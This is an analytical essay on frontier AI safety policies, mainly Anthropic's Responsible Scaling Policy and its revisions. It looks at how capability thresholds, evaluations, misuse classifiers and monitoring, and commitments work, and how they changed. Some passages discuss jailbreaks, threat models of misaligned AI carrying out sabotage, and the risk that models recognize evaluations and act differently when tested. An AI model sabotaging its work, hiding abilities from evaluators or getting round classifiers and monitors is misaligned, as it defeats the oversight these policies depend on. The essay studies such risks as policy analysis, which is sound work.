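# Responsible Scaling Policies as Voluntary Commitments: What Can Be Measured, and What Carries Over to the Next Model

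## How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out what it will do when its models become able to cause severe harm. The developer names the dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and specifies stronger protections for each. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier safety policies" for the whole class, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. It describes them as policies in which developers commit beforehand to safety measures that take effect if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

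These documents deal mainly with catastrophes. Anthropic reserves its RSP for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and handles everyday misuse through other rules. The policies began as voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still describes the RSP as a voluntary framework. Some jurisdictions, however, now require large developers to publish something similar.

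### Why safeguards follow capabilities

A developer could put its strictest protections on every model from the start, but that would be expensive and would burden legitimate users, since a filter that stops a would-be poisoner also stops some toxicologists. The developer could instead wait for clear proof of danger, but that proof might be a disaster. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

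A scaling policy ties safeguards to capabilities through rules of the form "if a model can do X, then the developer must have Y in place". For example, a model needs a weapons filter only if it can help someone build a weapon, and the filter must be in place before people outside the company use the model. Nobody has to predict when models will be able to do X, so people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can still agree on the rule. But they do have to agree on what counts as X and how to find out whether a model can do it.

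### One rule, from threat to decision

Biological weapons make a good example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a rule about them.

The rule starts from a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. In this case, the threat is roughly that people who want to cause mass death but lack the training to make and release a pathogen could get part of that training from a model that explained the steps and corrected their mistakes. The threat model also has to cover how these people would get the model's help. Anthropic says in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its threat model for weapons of this kind involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It considers a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's protections across many requests, more likely to lead to that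 situation than theft of the model. This judgement affects which protections matter most.

Next the developer turns the threat into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The other two companies set similar thresholds. The table gives their wording as of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

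| Developer and threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical/biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI, "High" | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
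| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale, in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

The last column affects what counts towards a threshold. Under OpenAI's wording, advice that was already available from a search engine in 2021 does not count, but advice available from a rival's chatbot today does, because that chatbot did not exist in 2021. None of the three thresholds contains a number, and a model could plausibly meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, or the reverse.

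Developers usually set another threshold above this one. Anthropic's concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. OpenAI's threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

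The developer assesses a model by running evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show whether it has a given ability or tendency. Because the developer cannot let someone attempt a real attack with the model's help, it tests for things that should accompany the dangerous ability. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which examine how much a model helps novices at a task. Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. The results depend partly on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A determined attacker will make that effort too, and too little elicitation during testing can make a capable model look harmless. Developers publish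 many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

Tests rarely give a clear answer, and a developer may have to act while still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In these cases, the "if" condition in the rule was closer to failing to show that a model lacked the ability than to proving that it had it.

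Once the developer treats the threshold as crossed, it has to have the matching safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, and for biological weapons there are two main kinds, because an attacker can either misuse the developer's product or steal the model. Against misuse, Anthropic in October 2024 published a non-binding plan with four layers:

- access controls, which adjust the protections to the kind of user, so that a vetted partner with a beneficial purpose can work under looser filters;
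- classifiers, separate machine-learning models that read a user's request and score the answer for danger while the main model is still producing it;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans content and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one for detailed analysis;
- a rapid-response procedure for new jailbreaks, with retraining of the classifiers against them.

Theft requires different measures, because a thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) can run it without any filter. Anthropic's plan included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and using decoy weights to expose intruders.

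A list of measures does not show that they are enough. In its current policy, Anthropic therefore recommends that any frontier developer at this threshold make a strong argument that using the product or stealing the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Engineers in other industries call a structured, evidence-backed argument of this kind a safety case.

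The last step is the decision to train or release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it or the company's own staff use it.

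The original rule requires the developer to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, but it still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections for the biological threshold.

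### Origin and spread

METR proposed the general idea in 2023, and the first version of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that all three were public before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put the necessary mitigations in place.

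Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, by METR's count, twelve companies had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

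The count of twelve policies overstates how many contain if-then rules. METR identified nine common elements and found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities during evaluations. Only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all nine elements. Cohere's, by contrast, is largely about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. These counts describe the policies as they stood when METR examined them, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

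Scaling policies have also spread in China, through somewhat different channels. According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include assessments before release. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One of its red lines concerns lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents.

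More recent policies tend to be longer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### AI Safety Levels and the versions of the RSP

The older literature often uses the abbreviation ASL, for AI Safety Level. Early editions of the RSP arranged protections in numbered levels, each with a list of required controls, and more dangerous models required higher levels. In version 1.0, the term applied both to models ("an ASL-2 model") and to the protections around them. From version 2.0, it referred only to the protections. ASL-2 was the standard for models that had not reached a harmful threshold. ASL-3 added a deployment standard against misuse and a security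 standard against theft, and the biological-weapons threshold described above was one of the triggers for it. Anthropic still uses the levels as labels for protections already in place, which is why it promises in its current policy to maintain "ASL-3 protections". It no longer uses them to specify what future models will need, because it found a fixed list of controls too rigid.

Nine versions of the policy have appeared, according to the dated list that Anthropic keeps on its website.

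| Version | Effective date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |

The second version came thirteen months after the first, while the last five all took effect within five months. In mid-November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

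Suppose Anthropic tests a model and cannot rule out that it would help a novice build a biological weapon. The company adds the required filters and security, then releases the model with a system card. People outside the company can read the card, but they did not run the tests, and most of them cannot inspect the safeguards. Some months later, the company trains a successor with different abilities, perhaps under a revised policy. Can anyone tell whether a developer is keeping its scaling policy? If it did so for one model, can we infer anything about the next?

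## The difference between a commitment and a measurement

A developer's safety documents contain findings about its models and promises about its own behaviour, and an outsider has to check the two in different ways. A measurement is a finding about a particular model, or about the pace of progress, reached by a stated method at a stated time. Whether it is correct depends on the thing measured at that time, not on what the developer does later. For example, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research.

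A commitment is a statement that the developer will or will not do something. No test on the day of the promise can show whether the developer will keep it, because that depends on what the developer does afterwards. A developer can fix an error in a measurement by correcting the report, but it cannot undo a broken commitment by rewording it.

Some commitments are much easier to check than others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what people inside the company believe, so an outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken it. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic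 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anyone who knew the dates when the wait and the use began could check this by counting the days between them.

Other promises depend on a phrase that people can interpret differently. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that AI companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He and Anthropic could agree on every document an evaluator saw and still disagree about whether the company kept its commitment.

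### Two ways for a rule to fail

A rule of the form "if a model can do X, then the developer must have Y in place" combines a measurement with a commitment. It can fail because the developer misjudges whether the model can do X, or judges correctly but does not put Y in place.

In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. If they had, Anthropic was wrong to conclude that they hadn't, but it had not necessarily broken a promise.

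Anthropic's first annual review of its policy, in October 2024, described failures of the other type. The company finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had in effect promised a measurement it did not know how to make. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

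The two failures are easiest to tell apart when the trigger is a fact about the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the trigger is often the company's own conclusion. The automated-research threshold counts as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. A slow or mistaken determination therefore delays Anthropic's obligations without breaching them.

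A commitment with serious consequences can also distort the measurement that activates it, because it gives the developer a reason to measure badly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it rewrote its policy. Under the old rules, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

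### Seven kinds of sentence

Anthropic's policy contains almost no measurements. Those appear mainly in the company's system cards and Risk Reports (its periodic assessments of overall risk). Most of the policy's sentences about safety concern what the company or its rivals will, should or may do. These sentences fall into seven kinds, shown here with wording from version 3.4.

| Kind of sentence | Anthropic's wording | What would count as breaking it |
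|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | "We will not impose contractual non-disparagement obligations" that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns | A contract that discourages a former employee from doing so |
| Conditional commitment | "we will promptly notify the Board", if a report of noncompliance is substantiated and involves a material safety risk | Anthropic substantiates such a report and does not tell the board |
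| Commitment contingent on competitors | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, and carries on |
| Commitment to a procedure | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | More than six months pass without a report |
| Public goal | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Missing a goal breaks nothing, but hiding the miss would |
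| Recommendation to the industry | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Nothing that Anthropic does |
| Expectation | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" | Nothing, although the expectation may prove wrong |

An expectation is closer to a measurement than to a promise, because it is a forecast that later events can show to be false. A company whose forecast fails has made an error but has not broken its word. This difference is easy to miss when the forecast is about the company's own conduct.

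Commitments to a procedure are the easiest for outsiders to check because they often produce a dated public document, but they guarantee little about what the document will contain. Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review of its compliance roughly once a year. That review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it by publishing a thorough report on time, even if the report describes a dangerous model.

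Anthropic sets out its public goals in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promises to report on them. One goal in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. The bug bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal and later reported that it had done so early. If it had failed, it would only have had to explain the failure publicly. The company also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it cannot meet it. To show that Anthropic had broken that promise, someone would need to know why it changed the goal.

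### The three-column table

The central part of the policy is a table with three columns. The left column describes a capability threshold, the middle column gives Anthropic's plan as a company, and the right column gives its recommendation for every frontier developer. Anthropic separated the plan from the recommendation because it no longer thought it could promise the stronger measures alone. In summary, the four rows are:

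| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Extend the argument to well-resourced attackers |
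| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Argue strongly that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve the search for jailbreaks, and publish findings subject to external review | Argue strongly that neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders could use the models for catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

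"Misaligned" here describes a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its plan for such systems, Anthropic mainly promises to publish measurements, without promising that the results will be good.

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations varies by row. For known weapons and for misaligned systems, Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it states no such expectation. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which it could do while falling well short of the recommendation. The gap is clearest in the protection of model weights. The recommendations for novel weapons and for automated research would probably mean security near SL4, a level defined by RAND. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level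 adversaries and note that Anthropic used to present it as its own commitment.

The middle column is also less firm than its wording suggests. It uses "we will" throughout, but according to a footnote it only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. The column lists the jailbreak-finding target as something Anthropic "will" do at the automated-research threshold, while a very similar target in the Roadmap was a public goal. Williams and Freund read this row as a commitment to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. That seems the fairest reading, and it means Anthropic would break the commitment only by giving up the effort.

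### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would require Anthropic to do more. In each, Anthropic must first find out something about other companies.

In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes that its lead is significant. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. In the third, a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that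 Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

None of these promises covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic describes when explaining why it cannot adopt its industry recommendations alone. It says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open.

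Earlier versions of the policy also took account of competitors, but they started from strict requirements that competitors' behaviour could loosen. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The current policy starts from weaker requirements, which competitors' behaviour can raise. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the weaker plan therefore applies, whereas earlier versions would have kept the strict requirements in place. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

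In these promises, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A system card dated the day before put its newest released model below the threshold. Anthropic had arguably still satisfied half of the condition for the first scenario, because a model that it is about to develop also counts. The other half requires clear evidence about its competitors.

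### An argument in place of a passed test

In 2023 Anthropic relied on evaluations specified in advance. Such an evaluation has a task, a scoring method and a pass mark, so anyone with the score can apply the rule. In 2024 the company replaced these evaluations with an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The 2026 policy extends this approach to safeguards, recommending "a strong argument" that they are adequate instead of a list of required controls.

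Anthropic had practical reasons for the change. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and a fixed test could miss a new risk or trigger a warning too early. An argument can also combine types of evidence that cannot be measured on one scale.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August illustrates how such an argument works. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Four narrower claims support it. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately adverse training and on an examination of the training the models received. The conclusion is more confident than any of these four claims,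 which can be reasonable if the lines of evidence are largely independent, but is less so if one problem undermines several of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, which could be such a problem.

A reader can dispute any step in this reasoning, but no score determines whether the argument is strong enough, so somebody has to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. An outsider's disagreement with the company's argument is therefore not evidence that the company broke its commitment.

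thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's findings on capabilities, which he calls "a function of vibes". Anthropic had asked teams of experts to work on difficult biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. Anthropic's case against permanent tests does not answer him, because a company could state before each assessment which results would change its mind and still revise the tests for the next model.

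### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their rules

The rule for deploying a "High" model in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is a conditional commitment. It requires OpenAI to minimize the risks "sufficiently", a word that calls for much the same judgement as "strong" in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with comparable dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. As in Anthropic's 2024 exception, OpenAI starts from the full requirement, and competitors' actions can only lower it. Outsiders can look for the public acknowledgment.

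Google DeepMind relies more on procedure and recommendation. Under its 2025 revisions of the Frontier Safety Framework, a model at a critical threshold can go to general release only if an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company recommends security levels for protecting model weights to the whole field, and says that whether it adopts the framework's protocols itself may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic lists its own plan and its advice to the industry in separate columns, so it is easier to see which of the two a later decision would break.

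### Hard cases

Anthropic's plan for known chemical and biological weapons commits it to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Checking this commitment takes two measurements, one of the old protections and one of the new. Anthropic gives one reference point by promising that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, an early version of its misuse filters. But robustness depends on the attackers as well as the filter. An unchanged filter becomes less robust if attackers discover a better technique, so keeping the same filter might not maintain the protection. The fairest check would be to run the old and new filters against the same up-to-date attacks.

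Anthropic makes a weaker promise about the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. It will either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore satisfy the wording by dropping a safeguard and reporting the change, although it adds that it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

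A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold describes the evidence, not the model itself. It can become true because the model has improved or because the tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and the statement alone doesn't establish which. What the developer must do also depends on the rule in its policy. Anthropic's 2024 rule required the company to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, so failing to show this counted against release without stronger safeguards. But in version 3.4, the automated-research threshold requires a positive determination, so uncertainty alone does not meet it.

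Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The promise let the company act without settling the threshold question, because comparing a new model with its predecessor is easier than deciding whether it can replace a researcher.

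Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. The company said it had not determined whether the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had done with every earlier model. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force for just over a week, allowed the company to release a model if it showed that the model was far enough from the threshold or if it had the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic could not show the former, so it followed the policy by applying the safeguards, even though it had not found the dangerous ability.

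Acting this way greatly reduces the harm from misjudging the trigger. If Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, the filters were already working. If it could not, the main harm was to legitimate users whose questions the filters blocked. But we can then learn little about the model from its safeguards, and cannot infer that Opus 4 was dangerous just because it had ASL-3 protections.

The wording of two system cards shows how easily a reader might mistake a decision about safeguards for a finding about a model's abilities. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a judgement that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that the company would "treat" the new model as having that ability. The first card reported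 a finding and the second a decision about safeguards, but both releases carried the same biological protections.

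## Whether a company is bound by a policy it can rewrite

A developer can follow its scaling policy exactly and still do something that last year's version forbade, because it is allowed to change the text. This is the main sense in which the policies are voluntary. Contracts are voluntary too, but one party normally can't rewrite a contract alone, and a court can settle disputes about a breach. A developer writes its own scaling policy, judges whether it has complied, and can amend the policy if it no longer wants to comply.

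Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Staff can report to another executive instead, and if a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

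Under the amendment clause, Anthropic can change any commitment in its policy without advance notice, provided it publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect and lists the differences in a changelog. Anthropic would therefore break the policy if it ignored a commitment without first removing it through this process.

A company can also write exceptions into its policy beforehand. METR suggested one when it proposed scaling policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on that proposal and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, quotes the exception in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under it, a developer might continue scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state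 authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Companies' exceptions vary in strictness, from Anthropic's 2023 exception for an extreme emergency to Google DeepMind's loose statement that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on what others do. Outsiders can check even a loose exception more easily than an amendment, because the developer has described in advance the circumstances in which the exception applies, whereas it can amend the policy just because it prefers a different rule.

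### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic amended its policy to remove its best-known promise. The policy's changelog entry for October 2024 calls this promise "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 replaced it with the company plans and industry recommendations in the three-column table. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The policy still requires Anthropic to delay, but only in the competitor scenarios described in the previous section.

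Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's pause does not necessarily reduce it. A unilateral pause could even leave the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful companies could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

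This argument depends on the factual claims that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that Anthropic reduces risk by staying at the frontier more than it increases risk by adding to the race. Anthropic asserts both in the policy without measuring either, and Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Even if both claims are true, they mainly support an exception for a race against careless rivals, and Anthropic already had one. It also said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The new default is harder to justify, because it lets Anthropic continue when nobody knows enough about the rivals' safeguards. Which default is better depends on whether a needless pause or a needless risk would do more harm. Someone who thinks that a few months' delay would do little harm, and that a catastrophe could be irreversible, has good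 reason to prefer the old rule.

Anthropic seems to be sincere about the collective action argument. In November, Amodei called for legislation that could include "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would closely resemble the rule Anthropic had dropped for itself, except that it would apply to every developer. A company that simply disliked such rules would be unlikely to ask for a law imposing them.

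### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, giving his personal views, relies much less on coordination and writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem at all. He mainly argues that the old policy had design flaws and that people had mistaken a first version for a permanent commitment. He says the original aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a large voluntary pause was not a core goal.

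Karnofsky thinks the old policy achieved the first aim in part. Anthropic's researchers developed its misuse classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Installing the classifiers took cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities. These teams had to run the classifiers in production, deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the RSP, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

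The effect on security was more mixed. The company put a lot of work into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He also reports that staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. Outsiders had little chance of judging whether the company had met the standard when its own staff disagreed about what it required.

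Karnofsky thinks the approach failed at the higher levels. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting deployment so severely that the effect would be similar. With a target this hard to reach, the company could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

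He also argues that a unilateral pause would probably not persuade anyone else to stop, because the evidence is likely to remain ambiguous for a long time. He calls this the "grey zone", where a company can't show that risks are low but also can't show convincingly that they are high. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, despite a well-funded randomized controlled trial. A company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

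This is a strong case against the promise Anthropic had made about ASL-4, but a weaker one against firm promises in general, because Karnofsky himself gives the jailbreak work as an example of a firm promise that succeeded. In that case the company knew roughly what it had to build, and its policy did not allow it to release a model above the threshold until it had built it. The public goals in the new Roadmap have deadlines, but the company can still release a model if it misses one.

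Karnofsky replies that the pressure never required ironclad commitments, because companies will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they set for themselves. But missing a standard is embarrassing only if other people treat it as a failure. He also asks readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that changing a policy is bad. If they do, a company about to miss its standard can avoid much of the embarrassment by revising the standard first and giving a plausible explanation. He says it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but at Anthropic the company's own directors would have to make it hard.

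### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the February change accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Karnofsky expected this, and complained that many people regard any loosening of the policy as inherently dishonourable. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On a literal reading he is right, because the policy's own terms allowed Anthropic to amend it.

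But ordinarily, only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Readers had reason to think Anthropic was making that kind of promise, because it called the 2025 policy a public commitment in the policy itself. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic described its old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the exception that Karnofsky relies on. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone, and he says the company is responsible for it.

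How serious this is depends partly on whether anyone acted on the promise. Employees are the most likely to have done so. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't say how many had the pause commitment in mind, but anyone who did gave up other work partly because of a rule the company later deleted. It would be more serious if lawmakers had held off on regulating because companies promised to restrain themselves, but that would be hard to show, and Karnofsky says the policies were meant to make regulation easier.

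Later departures from Anthropic are poor evidence on this point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. She describes a complaint that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. People could object to that regardless of what they thought of the February rewrite.

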